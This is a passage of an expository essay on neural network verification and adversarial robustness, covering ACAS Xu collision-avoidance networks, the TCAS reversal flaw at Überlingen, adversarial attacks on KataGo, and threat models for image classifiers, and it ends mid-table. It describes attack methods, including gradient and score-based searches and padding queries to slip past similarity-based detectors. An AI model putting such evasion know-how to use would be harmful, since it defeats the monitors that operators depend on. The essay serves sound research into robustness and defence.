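The network scores five advisories and selects the one with the lowest score. One advisory is "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The other four are a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second.

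Two further quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the designers divided the time into nine steps, so there are 45 networks.

### Properties of single outputs

Katz and colleagues wrote ten open-loop properties and checked them with a new verifier, Reluplex. Under Property 2, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score of the five advisories when the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship. The property applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (10.6 miles) away and flies at 60 feet per second (41 mph) or less, while the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second (781 mph) or more.

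Reluplex found counterexamples to one property on 35 of the 36 networks it tested. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour in these counterexamples turned out to be acceptable, so the property was a poor measure of what the designers wanted. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get another turn advisory even when the intruder is far away.

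Marzari and colleagues later applied their approximate counting method to property 2. They list 34 networks that violate it, although another verifier they ran reported no violation on one of them. For the five networks in their main results, the lower bounds on the violation rate range from 0.45% to 2.35% and the upper bounds from 3.43% to 5.22%. The method is imprecise at such low rates. On property 3, which has no violations, it gave upper bounds of 2.3% to 2.9%.

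These rates weight all inputs covered by property 2 equally. The property covers 7.9% of the range of distances and 5% of the range of each speed, which multiply to about 0.02% of a network's possible inputs. Even at the upper bound of 5.22%, only about one in 100,000 of that network's possible inputs violate the property. Few real encounters involve speeds in those ranges. Marzari and colleagues call the violating inputs unsafe, but that claim is too strong, since Katz and colleagues had already reported that the behaviour was acceptable.

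Property 8 applies when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, and it allows only another weak left turn or "clear of conflict". The counterexample showed that the network's output did not match the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The verifier returned SAT for both properties, and only people who knew the system could tell which violation needed fixing.

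A proof of an open-loop property can also be weak evidence about collisions. Reluplex proved property 3 on all 42 networks it tested. This property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and approaching, with each aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds the aircraft meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn would move the ownship only about 20 feet sideways, so the network's sensible advisory comes too late to help.

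### Experts and border cases

In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) looked for counterexamples to robustness in one of the 45 networks. They grouped about 2.7 million inputs with known correct advisories into clusters of similar inputs that share an advisory. They then used Reluplex to check whether the network gave the shared advisory everywhere in each of the 40 densest clusters, and found counterexamples in six.

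The network's developers suggested a stricter test, in which the intruder's relative heading and both speeds had to match those of nearby inputs that the network handled correctly. Four clusters still had counterexamples. In some of them, the network advised a strong left turn where a strong right turn was correct.

Experts on ACAS Xu confirmed that these counterexamples were valid but said they were small-range or border cases, not interesting or crucial enough to matter. A year later, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) wrote in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* that the same experiments had found adversarial examples "of interest", and left out the experts' reservation.

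The experts may have been right. When two aircraft meet head-on, turning left and turning right can be equally good, so exactly where the network switches between them may not matter. But Gopinath and colleagues do not report simulating what happens after the wrong advisory, and an advisory's effect depends on the ones that follow it.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the closed loop. Under their specification, no encounter that begins outside the system's range of 60,760 feet may end in a near mid-air collision, which they define as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation.

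The test conditions are easy for the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The system chooses a new advisory once a second. A real system would also have to handle noisy sensors, slow pilots and intruders that turn, so it should at least be safe under the easier conditions of the test.

Most random starting positions never bring the aircraft close together, so Bak and Tran searched backwards from the near mid-air collisions:

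1. Divide all the unsafe states into small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the vertical separation is changing. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on each grid point. Keep only the states from which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the unsafe set.
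4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In the second case, replay the encounter without rounding to see whether the original system fails too.

Step 3 analyses a quantized version of the system, in which the networks receive rounded inputs. If the replay in step 4 is safe, the search continues with a finer grid.

The search usually found a counterexample in less than a minute, and the original system failed in the replays too. Bak and Tran describe four of them in detail.

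| Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | Final distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 309 feet | The system advised a right turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still met |
| 114 | 1,100 | 254 feet | The system turned the ownship back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | 498.5 feet | The aircraft started at different altitudes, and the system kept advising right turns until the end |
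| 111 | 390 | under 500 feet | The advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the aircraft met |

The second case worries Bak and Tran most. The intruder was approaching from behind, and the ownship had already moved clear of its path. If the ownship had flown straight, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet away, based on the starting positions and speeds they give. The system instead advised right turns for almost a minute and caused a near mid-air collision. The violations of property 2 looked harmless because they amounted to unnecessary turns, but this case shows that such turns can be dangerous in other encounters.

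Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix the first case, because the system would start turning earlier. The direction of the turn seems to have mattered too. A left turn at the same rate would have kept the aircraft about 2,700 feet apart, by a rough calculation from the same starting positions.

In the fourth case, the likely cause is the way the networks receive angles. When the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, its direction jumps from −180 degrees to 180 degrees, although it has barely moved. The advisory changed from left to right at this jump. An expert looking only at that one output might have called it a borderline case.

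### How often did the closed loop fail?

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same ideal conditions, with starting angles and speeds drawn uniformly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 with the vertical separation shrinking over time.

| | Average failures per batch | Rate |
|---|---|---|
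| Same altitude | 17.07 | $1.1\times10^{-5}$, or one in 88,000 |
| Changing vertical separation | 0.07 | $4.7\times10^{-8}$, or one in 21 million |

The second rate rests on only about seven failures in 150 million simulations, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

In the same-altitude failures, the ownship was slow, averaging 133 feet per second (91 mph), and the intruder was fast, averaging 998 feet per second (680 mph). Bak and Tran reverse the two in one sentence of their paper, which contradicts these averages. Such an encounter is plausible, for example between a slow drone and a fast jet, but uniform sampling doesn't show how common it is.

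The random simulations missed whole kinds of failure. In 150 million same-altitude runs, the fastest ownship in any failure flew at 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a failure with the ownship flying at 882. The slowest intruder in any failure found by random simulation flew at 928 feet per second, compared with 390 in the fourth counterexample.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which they could prove the quantized version safe. They proved that it never has a near mid-air collision when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (680 to 820 mph). Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second it can have one, as the third counterexample in the table shows. They also proved it safe when the ownship flies at exactly 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185.

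These proofs do not cover the original networks, which might behave differently between the grid points. Engineers could make the proofs apply by adding the rounding step to the real system, which usually reduces performance slightly. The first proof would still cover only very fast aircraft.

An earlier evaluation of the networks, which Bak and Tran cite, put the probability of a near mid-air collision at about $10^{-4}$, roughly nine times the same-altitude rate in their own simulations. The two figures measure different things. The earlier evaluation drew its encounters from statistical models of how aircraft manoeuvre and included errors in sensing and control. Its figure is therefore closer to a failure rate in use, but it doesn't show whether the networks or the other errors caused the failures. Bak and Tran's simulations isolate the networks, but the uniform weighting makes their rate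 a poor forecast of failures in use.

Near mid-air collisions are a proxy for collisions. In the third counterexample, the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they reached the same altitude, and the encounter would not have counted as a failure if they had been another 1.5 feet apart. Bak and Tran don't estimate how many near mid-air collisions would be actual collisions. If the passing distances were spread evenly between 0 and 500 feet, and two small drones at the same altitude touched only when their centres passed within 20 feet, 4% of the near mid-air collisions would be collisions, and the same-altitude rate would fall to about one in 2.2 million. Larger aircraft would collide more often.

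### The risk ratio

Aviation engineers usually judge a collision-avoidance system by its risk ratio, which compares the risk with the system to the risk without it:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\Pr[\text{near mid-air collision with the system}]}{\Pr[\text{near mid-air collision without it}]}.$$

We can estimate this roughly for Bak and Tran's same-altitude simulations. If neither aircraft turned, the intruder would be equally likely to move in any direction relative to the ownship. Starting about 62,000 feet away, it would pass within 500 feet with a probability of about

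$$\frac{500}{\pi \times 62{,}000} \approx 0.0026,$$

or one in 390. Checking positions only once a second would miss some of these. With the system, the rate was one in 88,000, so the risk ratio is around half a percent. Under ideal conditions and uniform weighting, a system with proven counterexamples still prevented more than 99% of near mid-air collisions.

Aviation can accept a system with known failures because no advisory can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that manoeuvres to hit the ownship. Requiring zero failures would rule out every system, including ones that prevent most collisions.

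But the ratio combines two kinds of failure. Let $B$ be the number of near mid-air collisions that would happen without the system, $U$ the number of those it fails to prevent, and $I$ the number of new ones it causes. Then

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{U + I}{B}.$$

If $B$ is 1,000, a ratio of 1% could mean that the system failed to prevent ten near mid-air collisions and caused none, or that it prevented all 1,000 and caused ten new ones. Bak and Tran point out that in their second counterexample the system causes a near mid-air collision between aircraft that would have been safe without it, and that a good risk ratio doesn't rule such cases out.

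The ratio also depends on how pilots behave. Crewed airliners use an older system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft both have it, their units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gives risk ratios for TCAS version 7.0 and for a corrected version. One set of simulated encounters came from a model of European airspace. The other came from a standard model of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which tests the logic harder but doesn't represent any real airspace.

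| | European model, version 7.0 | European model, corrected | ICAO model, version 7.0 | ICAO model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews obey TCAS | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| One crew does not obey | 19.0% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.7% | 12.5% | 9.9% | 9.3% |

The first row alone gives almost no reason to make the correction. Chabert notes that the risk ratio is not precise enough to show the improvements that the simulations found in the affected encounters when both crews obey. The main benefit is in the second row, and a fatal accident of the kind that row covers had already happened by 2004.

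### A known flaw in TCAS

If one crew flies against its advisory, TCAS is supposed to reverse both advisories. For example, if the crew told to climb descends instead, the other crew, which was told to descend, should now be told to climb. Chabert reports that engineers found a flaw in this logic in early 2000. In some realistic encounters, such as when a pilot followed a late instruction from an air traffic controller, the reversal came too late or not at all.

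One reason was that the software, in checking whether a reversal was needed, assumed that its own aircraft was obeying the current advisory. Another was that only one of the two units, chosen by its transponder address, could start a reversal.

Engineers drafted a first correction in 2000, but it was not yet in use when the failures began to appear in real traffic. In January 2001, two Japan Air Lines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although TCAS had told them to climb. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a sudden evasive manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Chabert lists further cases in Belgium, France and Germany over the next 13 months.

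On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. TCAS then issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb faster and the Boeing to descend faster, but never reversed them. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first advisories. The official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), records 71 deaths.

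Chabert concludes that TCAS operated according to its specification, although the reversal logic did not achieve its purpose. A verifier checking the software against that specification might therefore have found nothing wrong. In a reversal, TCAS would have instructed the Boeing's crew, who were obeying it, to climb away from the Tupolev. Chabert says only that the correction could have helped by making a reversal possible.

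The flaw was also only one of several causes. According to the FAA, German investigators named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advisory. One controller was working at two screens, maintenance had disabled a visual collision warning and the main telephone system, and the two airlines had trained their crews differently on whether TCAS or the controller had priority. TCAS was meant for situations where other safeguards had already failed, so its performance in ordinary encounters was a poor guide to how much this flaw mattered.

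In mid-2002, engineers put the probability of this failure, a late reversal while the other aircraft flew against its advisory, at $4.7\times10^{-6}$ per flight hour in European airspace, or about five cases in every million hours. To stay within aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour, fewer than one in 4,700 of these cases could end in a collision. Of the five that Chabert lists up to July 2002, one did. One in five is certainly too high an estimate, because a collision always becomes known and a harmless late reversal may not, but it gives little reason to assume that the failure was rare enough to ignore.

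There was also a reason not to rush the correction. The first version could help in only half of the cases, because of the rule about which unit could start a reversal, and it made some simulated encounters in US airspace worse. Chabert's revised version (2004) did better in simulations of the Überlingen collision and three earlier incidents, and the tests found no new near mid-air collisions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2009), which evaluated the revised version, says that improvements to the TCAS logic are hard to design and validate because the logic is complex and has changed over many years.

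The correction eventually became part of TCAS version 7.1. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) was still analysing the flaw in version 7.0 ten years after its discovery. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that researchers had identified eight other cases in Europe over five years. MITRE, the US organisation that developed the TCAS logic, counted 12 known incidents, most of them found through monitoring programmes. Monitoring had found cases whenever it was done, and they were not confined to any particular airspace, altitude range or airline. So the flaw had probably seemed rarer than it was because few people were looking for it.

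## When does a rare failure become exploitable?

Nobody was trying to trigger the flaw in TCAS, so the danger depended on how often late reversals happened by accident. An attacker chooses the input, so they can repeatedly cause a failure that ordinary use would almost never produce.

Suppose an attacker pays $C$ to find a failure and $c$ each time to deliver it to the system. Each delivery works with probability $s$ and brings a gain of $G$, and the attacker can make $n$ attempts before the defender blocks the method. The attack pays if

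$$n\,(sG - c) > C.$$

The violation rate does not appear in this formula. It affects $C$ if the attacker tries inputs at random, but there are much better ways to search. Access to the model matters more, because someone with a copy can study it in private, while an outsider has to send queries to the running service.

For example, suppose an attack costs $10,000 to find and $1 to deliver, works one time in five, and earns $50 when it works. Each attempt makes an average of $9 after the delivery cost, so the attacker needs about 1,112 attempts to break even. If a defender blocks the method after 500 attempts, the attacker loses money on average.

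### A failure with a rate of one in a trillion

If the decision boundary of a CIFAR-10 photograph classifier is flat and lies 0.703 from a clean image, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 pushes a copy of that image across the boundary with probability $\Phi(-7.03)$, or about $10^{-12}$. A service that handles a million such noisy images a day would make its first error after about 2,700 years, on average.

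An attacker needs a change of length 0.703. Spread evenly, that is about 0.013 per number, or just over three brightness levels in an 8-bit image. With a copy of the network, the attacker can compute the gradient, which is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and change the image in that direction. If the service only returns its scores, the attacker can alter part of the image, see whether the score for the right class drops, and keep the alterations that lower it. Either way, the attacker can tell whether a change has brought the image closer to being misclassified.

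*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that such searches against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network needed an average of about 7 queries with gradients and 63 with scores alone. The table applies these figures to the one-in-a-trillion failure, assuming the service charges $1 per 1,000 images.

| How the error turns up | Images needed | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
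| Ordinary use, a million images a day | $10^{12}$ | 2,700 years |
| Random noise sent to the service | $10^{12}$ | $1 billion |
| Search guided by scores | about 63 | 6 cents |
| Search guided by gradients, on the attacker's own copy | about 7 | practically nothing |

The count of 63 queries may be too low. All 100 of Eykholt and colleagues' score-based searches succeeded, but the network still classified 42.67% of images correctly in a separate test of the same attack. The searches may have run longer or made larger changes than that test allowed. Even a hundred times as many queries would cost only about $6.

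Another failure with the same rate could be very hard to find. For example, a network might fail only when 40 particular pixels are bright or dark in one exact pattern. Those pixels have about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, and nearly right ones produce normal scores, so an attacker querying the network can do no better than guess. An attacker with a copy of the network that can process a million images a second could still try every pattern in 13 days, and anyone who had planted the failure would already know the pattern.

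### A superhuman Go program that loses to a trick

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, a program published in 2019, plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

The attacking program played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weaker ones, and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. During games it could only make legal moves, so carrying out the attack required nothing more than playing KataGo.

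The first attack exploited KataGo's tendency to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, choosing each move from its network's output without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

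Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against KataGo with the rule in place. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

More search didn't make KataGo safe from the attacker. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It also won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take KataGo over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

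The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, who aren't fooled by its method. Training it took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, a large amount for an amateur attacker. But Wang and colleagues found that people could learn the method from its games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied them and won more than 90% of matches against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

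People also used the method against other leading Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it had trained only on KataGo. A person who understands the method can adapt it to a new opponent.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years by then, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Ordinary opponents probably had no reason to steer a game towards such a ring. KataGo's excellent record against them was poor evidence of how it would do against an opponent looking for a weakness.

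### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack had already begun. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. After further training, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

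In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained a new attacker against each finished defence.

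| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. All the attacks in the table use some kind of ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

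The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. One new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits against the program from the nine-round experiment, after training with less than 5% of the computation used for that program. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and more training didn't help. Tseng and colleagues also cite other researchers' finding that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers was more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable.

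Blocking a known attack takes fairly little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But KataGo learned to resist particular rings, while human players who understand the danger can handle all of them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, but none of the defences they tested came close to removing the weakness.

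### Assumptions that favour the attacker

Attackers have unusually good conditions in Go, since anyone can download KataGo and practise against it. Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers often assume similar access to systems where real attackers wouldn't have it.

Eykholt and colleagues examine a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The imagined attacker is a doctor or nurse who has full access to the detection model and knows part of the hospital's access log. In one test, the attacker knows 30% of a week's log, or about 24,700 entries. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe about 140 entries. Hospital staff would also have no obvious way to get the model, and anyone in the IT department who could get it might be able to bypass it.

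A further assumption is that nobody notices the search. Successive queries in an attack usually differ very little, so Eykholt and colleagues tested three simple detectors that store the last 50 queries and raise an alarm when a new one is too similar to any of them. They caught between 51 and 94 of 100 attempts, depending on the detector, the network and the attack. The detectors did worst against gradient attacks on the ordinary network. These attacks often succeeded in the first round, before there were earlier queries to compare.

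An attacker can hide the search by sending unrelated images between the suspicious ones. In the experiments, the success rate rose to almost 100% once the gaps were long enough. This requires extra queries, and the attacker has to guess how much of the query history the detector stores. Spreading the queries over several accounts might also work. Monitoring can't detect a search that runs on the attacker's own computer, as the search against KataGo did.

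### What attackers have been seen to do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose neural network detects phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords and other personal details). In July 2022 the network could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand.

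Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks such as blurred or cropped images and misspelt words, but no sign of the attack algorithms in the research literature. Attackers had known these tricks for decades, and the tricks still worked against a modern detector.

This is good evidence that simple methods are common, but weaker evidence that advanced ones are absent. The sample contained only pages that the network could not classify confidently. A carefully optimised page that the network confidently classified as harmless would not have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

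In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Attackers with that knowledge may not find it worthwhile to compute gradients.

An attacker often has to do more than fool the network. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones try to block automated behaviour such as mass querying. A phishing page must also deceive its human readers, and Apruzzese, Conti and Wang point out that most studies of these attacks don't test whether it does. Each of these obstacles lowers $s$ in the formula above or raises the attacker's costs.

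### The price of a robust model

If few attackers use adversarial examples, a defence that makes the network less accurate may do more harm than good. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, set out a simple model of this trade-off. Let $A$ be the ordinary network's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary network, and that the robust one does as well on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the two networks are equally good when

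$$z = A\,p.$$

With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs being attacks, robustness is worth having only if it costs less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

Eykholt and colleagues' measurements allow a more realistic comparison. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 93.07% of images correctly when they were unaltered and 2.25% under a gradient attack. An adversarially trained version classified 82.60% correctly when they were unaltered and 51.59% under attack. If all errors are equally harmful, the adversarially trained network is better only when attacks make up more than about 17.5% of inputs. If an error caused by an attacker is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary one, that threshold falls to about 0.21%.

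The answer therefore depends heavily on two numbers that companies seldom know. One of them, the share of inputs that are attacks, can change suddenly. That share was apparently zero for three years for KataGo's ring weakness, until a method appeared that any strong player could learn.

Raff and colleagues recommend trying cheaper protections first, such as requiring a model's users to identify themselves, retraining the model regularly, and having people check a random sample of its decisions. They also cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a network succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything about it.

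They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also discuss a case in which a robust model was one of the few workable defences. Researchers took apart the antivirus program Cylance, found the list it used to recognise harmless files, and copied text from that list into malicious files, which the program then accepted. The program had to run on customers' computers, so the company couldn't stop people from studying it.

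### Why so few attacks are on record

A lack of recorded attacks could mean that attacks are rare or that people seldom notice them. If investigators recognise and record each attack with probability $D$, independently of the others, then by the reasoning behind the $3/n$ rule, an empty record is compatible with up to about $3/D$ attacks, or 300 if $D$ is 1%. Nobody knows $D$, but it may be low for adversarial examples, because a misclassified file or image looks like any other mistake.

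*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, but it takes this from earlier work, and repeating the claim doesn't necessarily add evidence. The paper gives better reasons to expect few such attacks, because it points out that outsiders can't see the detector's gradients, have no easy way to query it, and can easily make simpler changes that need no knowledge of the model.

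Attackers may also have easier ways to get what they want. Raff and colleagues note that standard tools for disguising malware already defeat antivirus programs, and that someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan could more easily alter the patient's record. If this explanation is right, attacks on models will become more common as defenders close the easier routes.

Low stakes probably explain part of the silence too, since there is little to gain from beating a Go program. Criminals did attack a model in 2018, when a lot of money depended on it. Two fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and a deepfake app to pass a facial recognition check, feeding the images to the software through a modified phone. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices, and Raff and colleagues put the proceeds at $77 million. Eykholt and colleagues count this as a real case of adversarial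 evasion, though closer to brute force than to a published attack. It wouldn't count as an adversarial example in the narrow sense of a small change to a correctly classified image, so whether such attacks happen depends partly on how they are defined.

Most published vulnerabilities in ordinary software also have no recorded attacks. Security teams still treat these flaws as real, but they usually fix the ones under attack first. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points to a difference in how hard flaws are to find. It describes remote attacks that take full control of a major operating system as beyond most attackers, but calls exploiting machine-learning systems "often alarmingly easy". That 2023 comparison holds only while software flaws remain hard to find.

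If models are that easy to fool, difficulty can't be the main reason for the shortage of recorded attacks. Low gains, easier alternatives and poor detection are more likely reasons. The first two can change even if the model stays the same, for example when a company starts using an existing classifier to approve payments. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the attacker's easiest option. They advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

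## Have robustness researchers read too much or too little into adversarial examples?

Szegedy and colleagues did not present adversarial examples as a security problem in 2013, but other researchers soon did. By 2018, Ma and colleagues were calling them a "major security concern in real-world applications of DNNs" (deep neural networks), and dozens of papers had proposed defences against small changes to images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that these defences had little to do with any real attacker. The objection came from inside the field, since Gilmer had led the study of concentric spheres and his co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped write both early papers on adversarial examples.

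### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues treat an attack as a game whose rules determine what the attacker can submit. They describe five possible sets of options, which they call action spaces.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person could detect | They found no convincing one |
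| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look genuine to a person | Wearing a disguise to get past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or does the required job | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

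In the boxing example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view match to people who haven't paid. The website's software compares each stream with the original broadcast and shuts down copies. The pirate has to keep the match watchable but has no reason to hide the changes, because the viewers want to see the match and will put up with odd cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Pirates already use such tricks, and a small norm ball around the original video contains none of them. Even moving a picture sideways by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice, is a large change under the usual distance measures.

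Well over fifty defence papers used much narrower rules, under which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within a norm ball. These rules come closest to the indistinguishable perturbation, the only action space for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no real product or service that an attacker would want to fool that way. An attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from a different picture, although subtlety often helps, for example by delaying detection.

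The examples in the defence papers also tended to overlook easier attacks. Somebody who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, since the wind blows them over. Even if an altered sign fools the detector, the car may still stop. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines gains little from a number plate that only a computer misreads, because a person may review the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate in the photograph would stop both the computer and the person from reading it.

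### An attack that changes nothing

Gilmer and colleagues also propose a simple check, the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images and waits for a mistake. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered images.

*RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that gets 94.78% of unaltered test images right and an adversarially trained one from 2020 that gets 85.34% right. An attacker who submits random test images needs about 19 on average to find an error in the ordinary network and about 7 in the adversarially trained one, so this defence makes that attacker's job nearly three times easier.

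Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point in a separate passage of the same paper. In his view, how often a network misclassifies random test images matters most when there is no attacker. For security, it also matters whether errors are easy to find, occur in many different networks and can be repeated at will. His 2014 method produces one altered version of each image. Those versions take up none of the norm ball's volume, yet most undefended networks misclassify them. He would weight accuracy with and without an attacker by how often attackers are likely to be present. In the paper's example, one defence is worth using only if attackers using a particular method are present at least 7.1% of the time.

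The disagreement is partly about which attacker to expect. In the test set attack, someone submits holiday photographs until the model gets one wrong. This takes no skill, but the attacker can't choose which mistake the model makes. An attacker who needs one particular image misread gets little from this attack and a lot from Goodfellow's method.

### Does failure inside the ball predict failure outside it?

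The boxing example shows that the norm ball is a poor description of what attackers do, but errors inside the ball can still matter for security. An attacker allowed to make large changes can also make small ones, so a network that fails inside the ball also fails against any attacker whose options include the whole ball. This is the best argument for treating small perturbations as a minimal test. A network must pass it to be secure against someone who can upload any altered version of an image, though passing doesn't guarantee security.

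The argument assumes that the attacker can control individual pixel values, which is true of someone uploading a file but not of someone painting a physical object. It also assumes that the allowed changes are too small to alter what the picture shows. Even when both assumptions hold, a necessary test may not be the most urgent one. If cropping a pirated boxing match still gets it past a detector, making the detector robust to tiny changes won't stop the pirate.

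Only experiments can settle whether a network that does well inside the ball also does well outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best MNIST defence of the time, which Madry and colleagues had trained to resist $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. Nobody had broken it within that ball despite many attempts. The new attack could change the background by any amount but left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, and it reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack, which needed no access to the network's weights, drew a straight line across the image at a random angle and typically needed six tries to cause an error.

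Enlarging the ball would not have solved the problem, because a ball big enough to include the images with altered backgrounds would also have contained images of other digits.

In a similar example, Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones, by Engstrom, Carmon, Rice and their colleagues, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy simulated fog. The table gives the share of images each network classified correctly.

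| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, radius 8/255 | Heavy fog |
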